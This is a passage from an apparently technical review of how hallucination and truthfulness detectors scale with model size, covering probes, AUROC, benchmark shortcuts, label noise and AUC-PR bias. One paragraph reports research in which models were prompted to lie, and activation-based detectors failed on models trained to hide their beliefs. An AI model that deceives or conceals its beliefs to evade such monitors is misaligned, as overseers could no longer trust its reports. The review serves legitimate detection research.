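Qwen3's remaining error (1 − AUROC) falls by 20% to 30% with each doubling of model size, at the top of the range as well as the bottom, even though its AUROC gains shrink from 0.038 to 0.010. Llama's AUROC gain of 0.024 removes more than half of its remaining error. The difference between the worst and best of the seven readers on RAGTruth, 0.814 and 0.837, is almost the same size, but going from the worst to the best removes only an eighth of the remaining error.

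The remaining error (1 − AUROC) also better reflects what a user notices. Lee and colleagues estimate that raising AUROC from 0.941 to 0.954, at a fixed sensitivity of 0.90, cuts false alarms by 15 to 20%. That reduction is close to the 22% fall in the remaining error, whereas the 0.013 gain in AUROC looks trivial.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use the remaining error for this reason and warn that a bounded score can make a smooth trend look like saturation. They built a dataset of true and false statements from Wikidata facts. The two statements in each pair differ only in the answer, as in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". With a million labels and a probe that uses every layer, the error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 to 0.056 for the 72B. A power law fits the seven sizes well:

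$$E(N) = 0.147\,N^{-0.216}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters, so each doubling cuts the error by about 14%. The cut was between 7% and 24% in the four other families they tested.

Some plateaus remain under a different measure. In the work of Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5's error barely changes from 14B to 32B on TruthfulQA or FaithDial, and it rises from 0.026 to 0.032 on HaluEval. Mislabelled examples might explain some of the flattening. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class is wrong, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of $1-\varepsilon$, so mislabelling 3% of each class would cap every model's AUROC at 0.97.

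### Other explanations for the rise

Larger models have wider layers, so the probe gets more activations per token. According to Wu and Wei, the width of Qwen2.5 grows from 1,536 at 1.5B to 5,120 at 14B, and is still 5,120 at 32B. Lee and colleagues' scores also stop improving between 14B and 32B. Width may therefore explain the plateau, but this is only one step in one model family.

Within a single model, the number of activations a probe uses affects its score. Lee and colleagues found that a probe scored 0.896 with the 50 most useful activations, 0.919 with 100, 0.933 with 200 and 0.950 with all of them. The last gains are small, so width alone seems unlikely to explain Qwen2.5's rise of 0.053 on TruthfulQA. This is a rough guide, since a small model differs from a large one with its least useful activations removed.

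Wu and Wei couldn't separate the two explanations statistically, because width predicts probe error about as well as parameter count does. A classifier with more weights usually needs more labelled examples, but their last-token probe needed fewer on larger models. It took about 1,800 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score at 0.5B, and 15 at 72B. Extra features alone wouldn't produce this, so true and false statements seem to be easier to separate in the larger models' activations. Rathmayr and colleagues controlled for width directly on RAGTruth by compressing every model's activations to 512 values before fitting the probe, and the Qwen scores still rose with model size.

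The need for fewer labels has a side effect on any experiment with a fixed training set. In Wu and Wei's fit for the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, the share of the distance still to cover after $D$ labels is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(D\sqrt{N}/304\right)^{0.61}}$$

The TruthfulQA probes had about 3,300 training examples. With that many labels, the formula gives a remaining distance of 17% for a 1.5B model and 7.5% for a 32B one. The constants come from Wu and Wei's dataset and would differ for TruthfulQA, but part of the rise there may also be due to small models having too few labels. With many more labels, the large model's advantage could be smaller.

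Deeper models also have more layers to choose from, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation in probes for a different task, identifying the letters in words. The inflation ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy and did not generally grow with depth. LayerMix avoids most of this problem by choosing its layers within the training data.

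The models may also have seen the test questions, since TruthfulQA has been online with its answers since 2021. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), earlier research found that larger models memorise more of their training data, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a translation experiment in which contamination affected larger models more. Memorised answers could explain why scores rise most steeply on TruthfulQA, but so could larger models' greater knowledge of the world. Wu and Wei's results make it less likely that memorised questions explain the whole rise. They generated their sentences from templates and tested on kinds of fact that the probe's training set left out, and larger models still did better. The underlying facts were public, but knowing facts is a legitimate way to detect false statements.

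The way Lee and colleagues split their data may also have inflated their scores, as may have happened with Singh and colleagues. The TruthfulQA examples include about five answers to each question, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

The paper's controls address other doubts. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.610. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.500. A stricter form of cross-validation changed the estimates by no more than 0.010. Lee and colleagues also added multiples of $\delta$ to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B while it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Pushing away from the hallucinated mean raised accuracy and pushing towards it lowered it, with a total difference of 0.058. Ten random directions had no consistent effect. So $\delta$ is connected to how the model chooses answers, at least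 in this model. None of these controls deals with width or with questions seen in training, and a low score for length doesn't rule out other shortcuts in the wording.

### A direction that fails on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues report a serious limit on using the direction $\delta$, learned from prepared pairs, to judge answers a model writes itself. Qwen2.5 7B answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, giving 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. The direction $\delta$ had an AUROC of 0.477 on these answers, with a standard error of about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The mean difference between the model's own right and wrong answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Its cosine with $\delta$ was −0.095, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

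One possible reason is that $\delta$ partly measures disagreement between the text and what the model would have written. Prepared falsehoods often conflict with the model's beliefs, but falsehoods the model wrote itself usually don't, which would leave the probe little to detect. If this is right, $\delta$ could still work when one model checks another's text, which this pilot didn't test. The pilot also used only one model, so it can't show whether the failure shrinks as models grow.

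Other probes transfer a little better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to answers sampled from a language model. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it did better than guessing but missed most of the errors.

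Transfer between datasets is weak too. The mean differences from TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.12, while those from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories have a similarity of 0.85. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. When they adapted Mistral-7B probes to a new dataset with 500 labelled examples, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

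A larger model doesn't clearly help probes detect kinds of falsehood they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3 70B. They scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they were trained on, but a probe trained on one particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on five other types of true and false statements. An 8B Llama showed a similar pattern. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores.

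*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, from mean-difference probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on two sizes of Llama-2. The probes learned from statements that one number is larger than another and were tested on statements that one number is smaller. A classifier that used only the wording got every test statement wrong. The 13B model's probe was right 7% of the time, and the 70B model's probe 55%. The larger model's probe relied less on wording, but its accuracy was only slightly above chance.

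The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a comparable gap in a study of lying. Across 31 models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But the performance of activation-based detectors dropped sharply on models trained to hide their beliefs. Better detection in larger models on examples that researchers set up is therefore weak evidence about cases that arise in other ways.

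### Why RAGTruth looks flat

Expressed as remaining error, the results for Qwen readers show a large effect of size on some texts and a small one on others:

| Experiment | Test set | Sizes | AUROC | Fall in remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | TruthfulQA | 0.5B to 7B | 0.867 to 0.947 | 60% |
| Singh and colleagues | MedHallu | 0.5B to 7B | 0.974 to 0.990 | 62% |
| Singh and colleagues | RAGTruth | 0.5B to 7B | 0.825 to 0.835 | 6% |
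| Lee and colleagues | TruthfulQA | 3B to 14B | 0.925 to 0.968 | 57% |
| Lee and colleagues | HaluEval | 3B to 14B | 0.955 to 0.974 | 42% |
| Lee and colleagues | FaithDial | 3B to 14B | 0.946 to 0.963 | 31% |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | 3B to 14B | 0.879 to 0.894 | 12% |

The first row uses Qwen2 and the rest use Qwen2.5. The test set seems to matter more than the method. Singh and colleagues' detector improved as much on MedHallu as the probes did on TruthfulQA, so their method can improve with model size. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe, which resembles LayerMix, improved only modestly on RAGTruth. One plausible reason is that TruthfulQA tests factuality, where a larger model's greater knowledge helps, while RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a source.

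The choice of signal still matters somewhat. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how each layer changes the activations rather than the activations themselves, and describes its signal as "largely scale-invariant" after tests on the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Lee and colleagues found a steep rise between those two sizes when they used their own probe on the prepared pairs. The ICR method averaged only 0.578 on those pairs at about 7B, though its designers meant it for answers that the model is generating.

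Nobody has run LayerMix on RAGTruth with models of up to 70 billion parameters and full-length sources. If the remaining error halved between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, as it did on TruthfulQA, the narrow range of the seven readers' results would be due more to their detector and shortened sources than to the kind of error. If it fell by only a tenth, larger readers would be little better at detecting errors of that kind.

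## Whether the test sets can show an effect of size

Lee and colleagues' probes improved steeply with size on TruthfulQA, while Singh and colleagues' readers barely improved on RAGTruth. Either pattern could come from the test set as much as from the models. If a small model can solve a test set with a shortcut, a larger one has no room to improve. If a method barely beats guessing, its score stays near 0.5 whatever model it runs on. Wrong labels make a real gain look smaller and can make it look like a loss.

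*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the broadest check of these problems. It compares 22 detection methods on six test sets, using 12 open-weight models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and concludes that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build test sets. Its evidence for shortcuts is good, but several of its numbers conflict with each other.

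### Traces in the wording

The easiest way to get labelled hallucinations is to ask a model to write them, as *HaluEval* did with ChatGPT. The answers then need no separate labelling, but the right and wrong ones differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are true.

Even when one model writes both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, its instructions can make the two kinds differ in length. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers written by a Llama model for PHANTOM, a test set about US company filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer has fewer than 28 words, while half the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. A program that flags every answer of at least 28 words would therefore catch all the hallucinations and have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, without using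 the filings.

A detector trained on such examples can learn the trace instead of the task. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HaluEval, on RAGTruth's questions, and on their own TRIVIA+, whose errors arose naturally. They also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. These are the balanced accuracies, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

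| | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned Mistral 7B** | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge** | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The trained detector did better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but the judge, which had no training on these sets, did not. The detector probably did better because it had learned how ChatGPT words the errors it was told to make. HaluEval also has far more training examples, which may explain some of the gap.

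Automatic labels can create a similar link between wording and truth. Many researchers label an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* compares such labels with those of a language-model judge. One detector it tests uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, this detector had an AUROC of 0.85 with the word-overlap labels and 0.58 with the judge's. Scores based only on answer length did as well as some elaborate detectors.

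### A baseline that uses only the text

To measure such traces, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline called TxTemb. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, one per word, using TF-IDF: the number of times the word occurs in the answer, multiplied by a weight that is smaller for words found in many texts. It then compares two lists $u$ and $v$ by their cosine,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_w u_w v_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w u_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w v_w^2}}$$

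which is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. No language model is involved.

The table compares TxTemb with six of the 22 methods, all run on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT and SAPLMA are probes that learn from labelled examples. SAPLMA uses one layer's activations at the last token. DRIFT averages the activations over the answer at four depths and uses the differences between them. HaMI also learns from labels, while MIND trains on labels it derives from the model's uncertainty.

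| AUROC | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TxTemb** | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| **DRIFT** | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| **SAPLMA** | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| **MIND** | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| **HaMI** | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| **P(True)** | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
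| **SelfCheckGPT** | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

According to the paper, the prompts for the first four test sets contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Lee and colleagues' paired design avoids this leak by presenting one answer at a time, but it does not remove traces in the wording. For RAGTruth and HaluBench, the paper describes models answering freely and labels being added afterwards.

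TxTemb nearly solves HaluEval and does well on the legal questions. This shows that the wording of right and wrong answers differs, but not that a given probe relies on the difference. TxTemb also needs the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have. The published formula compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one and gives a single number per pair. The paper doesn't explain how that number ranks one answer above the other.

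Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a method's score as suspect if it is within 0.05 of TxTemb's. TxTemb scores 0.98 on HaluEval, so this rule would flag even a perfect detector there. Their rerun of DRIFT on freely written answers to HaluEval's questions is a better test, and in it DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute the drop to the shortcut, but the rerun also replaced errors written on instruction with natural ones, which may be harder to detect. The shortcut could therefore account for all or only part of the 0.34 drop.

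### Which methods held up

Most of the 22 methods were already near chance on HaluEval, even with the shortcut available. Only DRIFT, its variants and HaMI fell to chance when the shortcut disappeared, scoring 0.86 to 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.46 to 0.52 on RAGTruth.

According to the paper, only SAPLMA and DRIFT hold up consistently. On HaluBench, each averages 0.88 across the 12 models. Other methods trained on labels also did well on HaluBench, and several without labels reached 0.67, which is well above chance for 500 examples.

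However, HaluBench may contain more shortcuts than the paper suggests. TxTemb scores near 0.50 on freely written answers in one of the paper's figures, but 0.77 on HaluBench in its main table. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists HaluEval's questions among HaluBench's sources, so some of the hallucinations are probably the ones ChatGPT was prompted to write for HaluEval. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, the best of all 30 transfers between test sets, though the reverse transfer reached only 0.56. The survivors still beat TxTemb by 0.14, so the kind of wording TxTemb measures can't explain their whole score.

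Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call this the ceiling for detection on freely written answers. However, their table also contains scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They tested on 500 RAGTruth answers, 153 of them hallucinated. For a detector that guesses at random on this set, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.028. The scores of about twenty such detectors would range from about 0.45 to 0.55, so most of the reported scores can't be told apart from guessing or from one another.

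Higher scores are possible on RAGTruth, since Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on its news summaries alone. Those probes were trained on 15,090 responses, whereas DRIFT had only 400 and could easily have overfitted with 49,164 numbers per answer. The labels may also have lowered the scores, because they were made for responses by six models from 2023, none of which is among the 12. If Llama 3.3 70B wrote new answers, as the paper's description implies, the old labels would have little connection to them, and any method would score near 0.5.

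The choice of tasks in the sample may explain part of the difference from other studies. The paper describes its RAGTruth sample as news and questions, and the hallucination rate of 31% fits that. Without the descriptions written from structured data, which have the most hallucinations, a detector can't raise its score by recognising that task. In Dubanowska and colleagues' study, a logistic regression on Llama-2 7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.80 over all of RAGTruth, but 0.69 on questions alone, 0.66 on descriptions alone and 0.64 on summaries alone.

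### What the 12 models show about size

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the other 11 models only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. They conclude that DRIFT improves with size on TruthfulQA and that size is "irrelevant" on HaluBench. Comparing models within a family gives a different picture:

| AUROC, smaller to larger model | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA | SAPLMA, HaluBench | SelfCheckGPT, TruthfulQA | SelfCheckGPT, HaluBench |
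|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3, 4B to 12B** | 0.634 to 0.655 | 0.895 to 0.935 | 0.510 to 0.532 | 0.637 to 0.462 |
| **Qwen3, 8B to 32B** | 0.671 to 0.706 | 0.894 to 0.855 | 0.571 to 0.559 | 0.678 to 0.679 |
| **Llama 3, 8B to 70B** | 0.656 to 0.751 | 0.824 to 0.911 | 0.535 to 0.558 | 0.579 to 0.535 |

SAPLMA improves with size in five of the six comparisons. On HaluBench, its remaining error with the larger Llama is about half that with the smaller one (0.089 against 0.176), although the larger model also belongs to a later release. DRIFT also improves in five of the six, including all three on HaluBench. With two sizes per family, these comparisons can't show where the gains stop.

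Model family affects the scores about as much as size does. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores 0.874 with Qwen2.5 72B and 0.751 with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger gap than the one between the two Llamas. On HaluBench, it scores higher with Gemma 3 12B than with any other model, including those with 70 billion parameters or more. In a plot of all 12 models, these differences between families would blur the trend within each family.

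### False plateaus at the top and the bottom

SelfCheckGPT's score rises with model size in three of the comparisons above and falls in three. Its average over the 12 models is 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench. A researcher who had tested only SelfCheckGPT could have reported that detection doesn't depend on size, although SAPLMA improved with size on mostly the same models and test sets. When a method barely detects hallucinations, scores that stay flat across sizes are evidence about the method rather than about the effect of size. The near-chance scores on RAGTruth therefore can't support a plateau, even if they covered more models.

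At the top, the arithmetic is simple. Let a shortcut solve a share $q$ of the examples for a model of any size, and let $a$ be the accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy is

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

so any real gain shrinks by the factor $1-q$. If the shortcut solves 90% of the examples and a larger model raises accuracy on the rest from 70% to 90%, the measured score goes from 97% to 99%. HaluEval, where even Singh and colleagues' 0.5B reader scored 0.999, is close to this extreme.

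A shortcut can also make detection appear to improve with model size, if larger models are better at picking up faint cues in the wording. TxTemb scores 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so such cues could contribute to the rise in Lee and colleagues' results. They are unlikely to be the main cause, though, because Wu and Wei found that probe error fell with size even on pairs of template sentences that differ only in the answer.

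### The limit from wrong labels

Suppose a detector is right on a share $a$ of the examples, and a random share $e$ of the labels is wrong. The detector gets credit if it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e = a(1-2e) + e$$

If a fraction $e = 0.1$ of the labels are wrong, a true rise in accuracy from 85% to 95% appears as a rise from 78% to 86%, and a perfect detector scores 90%. The gap shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, so distinguishing it from chance takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples, or 1.6 times as many here.

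Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this by flipping 15% of TRIVIA+'s labels at random. Their judge's accuracy fell from 0.749 to 0.664, close to the 0.674 that the formula predicts. The predictions for two other prompted judges were also within about 0.01 of their measured accuracy.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of $e$. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the examples. On that assumption, the 91.8% agreement on RAGTruth's responses implies an error rate of about 4% per annotator. Niu and colleagues report that agreement on the exact spans was only 78.8%. TRIVIA+ has longer sources and was harder to label. After two rounds of training, its individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time, and a true gain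 of 10 points would appear as 7. The researchers removed the weakest annotators and collected up to six votes, so the final labels should be more accurate than this estimate.

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong, for example when they overlook the same subtle error. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled RAGTruth's test portion in *RT4CHART* and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators. In a separate relabelling of 408 responses, the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues used their new labels to evaluate their own detector, so an independent check would be welcome, but the original labels clearly undercount hallucinations.

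If "cases" means responses, the hallucinated share of the test portion rises from 35% to about 59%, and more than a third of the responses marked as clean contain a hallucination. Measured against the old labels, a detector that flagged exactly the right responses would have an accuracy of 76%. Its AUROC would be about 0.82 if it ranked obvious and subtle hallucinations alike. A detector that ranked the obvious ones higher would do better, which is how Rathmayr and colleagues could reach 0.894. A larger model that caught more of the subtle errors could therefore score lower, and scores based on the old labels would level off or fall where detection had improved.

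Labels written by a language model can distort the comparison in the other direction. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the human labels of TRIVIA+ with those of a commercial model, the measured accuracy of a judge given a few examples rose from 0.738 to 0.930. The score rose because the judge made many of the same mistakes as the commercial model, not because it had improved. If larger judges resemble the labelling model more closely than small ones do, such labels will make measured accuracy rise with size even where true accuracy is flat. HaluBench's labels also come from an automatic judge, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu.

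Mislabeled and ambiguous test examples are most likely to change the ranking of detectors whose scores are close. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares ten fact checkers before and after correcting labels and removing ambiguous examples. Four with similar scores changed places in the ranking.

### Why the scores don't form one curve

It would be convenient to collect scores from many papers and plot them against model size. Belikova and Rykov explain why this fails. They write the score of a detector $d$ on a test set $B$ as

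$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\big]$$

where $D_B$ is the test set's distribution of examples, $\ell$ is the label, $\hat\ell$ is the detector's verdict converted to the same format, and $\mu_B$ is the scoring rule. Everything except the detector belongs to the test set. If a small detector's score comes from $B_1$ and a large one's from $B_2$, the difference between them is

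$$\big[S(d_{\text{large}};B_2) - S(d_{\text{small}};B_2)\big] + \big[S(d_{\text{small}};B_2) - S(d_{\text{small}};B_1)\big]$$

and only the left bracket measures size. In Singh and colleagues' results, the 0.5B Qwen reader scores 0.999 on HaluEval and the 7B one scores 0.835 on RAGTruth. A curve through these two points would fall by 0.164. The effect of size on RAGTruth is a gain of 0.010, and the change of test set contributes a loss of 0.174.

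Belikova and Rykov trace such differences to three properties of a test set, including provenance and typology. Provenance is whether the errors arose naturally, arose under conditions chosen to provoke them, or were created by design, as in HaluEval. Typology is which errors the labels cover and distinguish. The mix of errors can change a score substantially. The detector that Chen, Zhu and Wang tested on financial answers missed 5.3% of hallucinations in its best category and 46.8% in its worst. If 80% of the hallucinations in a test set came from the best category and 20% from the worst, it would catch about 86% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 62%.

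The effect of granularity, the unit that annotators label, depends on the scoring rule. Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's marked spans as a prediction and scored them against those of the other annotators. When they widened the reference from text that most annotators had marked to text that at least one had marked, the exact-match score fell from 0.29 to 0.07, while a score that accepts any prediction inside a reference span rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

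Scores can differ widely between studies even when the model and test set are the same. With Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' probes have an AUROC of 0.955, while SAPLMA scores 0.656 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's experiment. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 answers and combined five layers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 1,634 answers and one layer, and compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. The gap of 0.30 is nearly three times the gain Lee and colleagues found between their smallest and largest models.

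## How detectable a model's own errors are as it grows

A larger generator usually makes fewer false statements, but the ones it still makes could be harder to detect. Most of the experiments so far can't settle this, because they gave every detector the same text. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) varied the generator in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* and reported that larger models hallucinated less and that detectors had more trouble with the errors that remained. This is early work, with models of at most 1.61 billion parameters. The drop in hallucinations is well supported, but the detection result depends on a score that falls as hallucinations become rarer, so it may only reflect that drop.

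### Training data with no unknown facts

Nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary language model's training text contained. A wrong answer could mean that the model never saw the fact, saw it but did not memorise it, or memorised a false statement from the text. Hron and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date.

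After training, each model was given a subject and a predicate and completed the object. A completion counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the training data. A program can check this, so the labels are free of the annotator errors that affect RAGTruth.

The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters. For a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less. Training a given model on more facts made it hallucinate more, because most facts in the graph can't be inferred from others and have to be memorised. After up to 200 passes over 1% of the graph, the largest model still got about 5% of its answers wrong on facts it had seen. On facts left out of training, every model got at least 50% of its answers wrong.

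Making the model always choose its most probable token reduced the error rate from 5% to about 1.5%. But many pairs have several valid objects, such as a paper's authors, and the model named fewer of them this way. Reaching even 5% had required a model about ten times larger than the usual rule recommended for that amount of data. Hron and colleagues therefore asked whether detectors could catch the remaining errors.

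### Detectors that grow with the generator

Each generator had its own detectors, trained on five completions per subject and predicate. In the sentence task, the detector processes the whole triple and classifies the object as hallucinated or not. In the token task, it checks the object token by token and must flag the first wrong token.

There were two types of detector. A "head" detector is a new output layer trained on the generator's activations while the generator's weights stay fixed, much like a probe. A "full" detector starts as a copy of the generator, and all of its weights are then retrained.

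So the generator and the detector grew together, as they do when each model checks its own work. The abstract also reports that a larger detector does better on a fixed model's outputs, but this result comes from comparing head detectors with full detectors, which have more retrained weights. No detector built from a larger model was tested on a smaller generator's text, so the experiment can't show whether that would help.

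Detection accuracy rose with the size of the generator. Hron and colleagues distrusted this result because accuracy rises as errors become rarer, even if the detector is no better at finding them. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) instead, and it was lowest for the largest generators.

### AUC-PR falls with the hallucination rate

The paper plots AUC-PR against each generator's hallucination rate. According to the caption, AUC-PR "does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations in the evaluation data". This is wrong, because a detector that guesses has an AUC-PR equal to that proportion. If every detector in the plot had guessed, the points would lie on a rising diagonal, with the largest models at the bottom left and the smallest at the top right. Hron and colleagues report the same ordering as evidence that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

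One can work out how far AUC-PR falls for this reason alone with a simple detector. Let its false-alarm rate be $f = s^k$ when its sensitivity is $s$, where a better detector has a larger $k$. Its AUROC is $k/(k+1)$ at any base rate $\pi$. Its precision does depend on $\pi$, and averaging the precision over all sensitivities gives

$$\text{AUC-PR} = \int_0^1 \frac{ds}{1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,s^{\,k-1}}$$

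These are the values for a mediocre detector ($k=3$) and a good one ($k=9$):

| Share of answers hallucinated | AUC-PR if AUROC is 0.75 | AUC-PR if AUROC is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The good detector's score drops from 0.92 to 0.70, although it separates wrong answers from right ones equally well throughout. The score could fall even if detection improved a great deal. A mediocre detector scores 0.79 on a small model that is wrong half the time, while a good detector scores 0.70 on a large model that is wrong 5% of the time.

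The paper also plots precision against recall for each generator, and the largest models have the lowest curves. This adds no independent evidence, since precision at any given recall falls with the base rate too. But the curves do make a proper check possible. Rearranging the formula for precision $P$ gives the false-alarm rate at each point:

$$f = \frac{s\,\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of hallucinations. The first has a precision of 0.90 on a generator that is wrong half the time, and the second has a precision of 0.60 on a generator that is wrong 5% of the time. The first wrongly flags about 9% of correct answers and the second about 3%, so the second detector is better despite its lower precision.

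Hron and colleagues did not balance the test sets, so each contained whatever mix of right and wrong answers its generator produced. Their limitations section acknowledges that this imbalance strongly affected the detectors and that they tried no correction beyond using AUC-PR and the curves. They argue that the inverse relation is probably general because it appeared consistently, but a bias common to every comparison would also produce consistent results.

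The imbalance also affects training, because a generator that is wrong 5% of the time supplies a tenth as many hallucinated examples as one that is wrong half the time. A detector trained on the more accurate generator's outputs could do worse because it has fewer hallucinations to learn from, even if they are no harder to recognise.

The same problem affects their comparison of the two tasks. The token task usually gave higher accuracy and the sentence task higher AUC-PR. If 5% of answers are wrong and every answer has three tokens, fewer than 2% of tokens are first errors. A lower base rate raises accuracy and lowers AUC-PR, so this difference, too, could have little to do with how well the detectors work. Their comparison of layers is more reliable because it uses one generator at a time. Head detectors did best on layers before the last one, as probes often do.

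The inverse relation is therefore unproven, though nothing here refutes it. Precision is still lower in ordinary use, so someone who checks a large model's answers will find that a larger share of the flags are false alarms. Testing whether the model's errors also look more like its correct answers requires AUROC, or test sets with equal numbers of each.

### A flat score that hides a rise

The AUC-PR problem can also hide an improvement. *Consistency Is the Key* presents a detector called ConFactCheck, which turns the names, dates and other key facts in an answer into questions and asks a model to answer them. It treats a fact as hallucinated if the new answer disagrees or if the model's token probabilities show little confidence. The researchers tried it with three sizes of Phi-3 and concluded that detection was similar across sizes. In each cell of this table, the first number is AUC-PR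 and the second is the hallucination rate, which a guessing detector would score:

| | NQ Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3 3.8B** | 0.69 − 0.65 = 0.04 | 0.74 − 0.69 = 0.05 | 0.63 − 0.49 = 0.14 |
| **Phi-3 7B** | 0.73 − 0.58 = 0.15 | 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 | 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16 |
| **Phi-3 13B** | 0.71 − 0.54 = 0.17 | 0.76 − 0.64 = 0.12 | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |

With the smallest model, the detector barely beats guessing on two of the three question sets. On those two sets, it does clearly better with the 7B model, and about as well with the 13B model as with the 7B. Subtracting the base rate is a crude correction, but it suggests that detection improves and then plateaus, which isn't visible in the raw scores. The generator and the model answering the questions changed size together, so the improvement could come from either.

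### Two more tests of size

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and concluded that family and size matter much less than the choice of detection method. The test set, HalluEntity, contains 157 short biographies with labels on 18,785 small units of text, such as a date or a place name. About 15% are hallucinated. ChatGPT wrote all the biographies and the 17 models only read them, so the study can't show whether errors become easier or harder to detect as the generator grows.

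All five methods start from how improbable each token is under the reader model. With Llama 3 8B, three of them had an AUROC of 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. The best, Focus, reached 0.78 by concentrating on keywords and treating tokens as more suspect when earlier ones were suspect. Its AUC-PR was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for plain improbability and 0.15 for guessing. Since most of the methods barely work on an 8-billion-parameter model, we would expect size to have a small effect whether or not larger readers hold more useful information.

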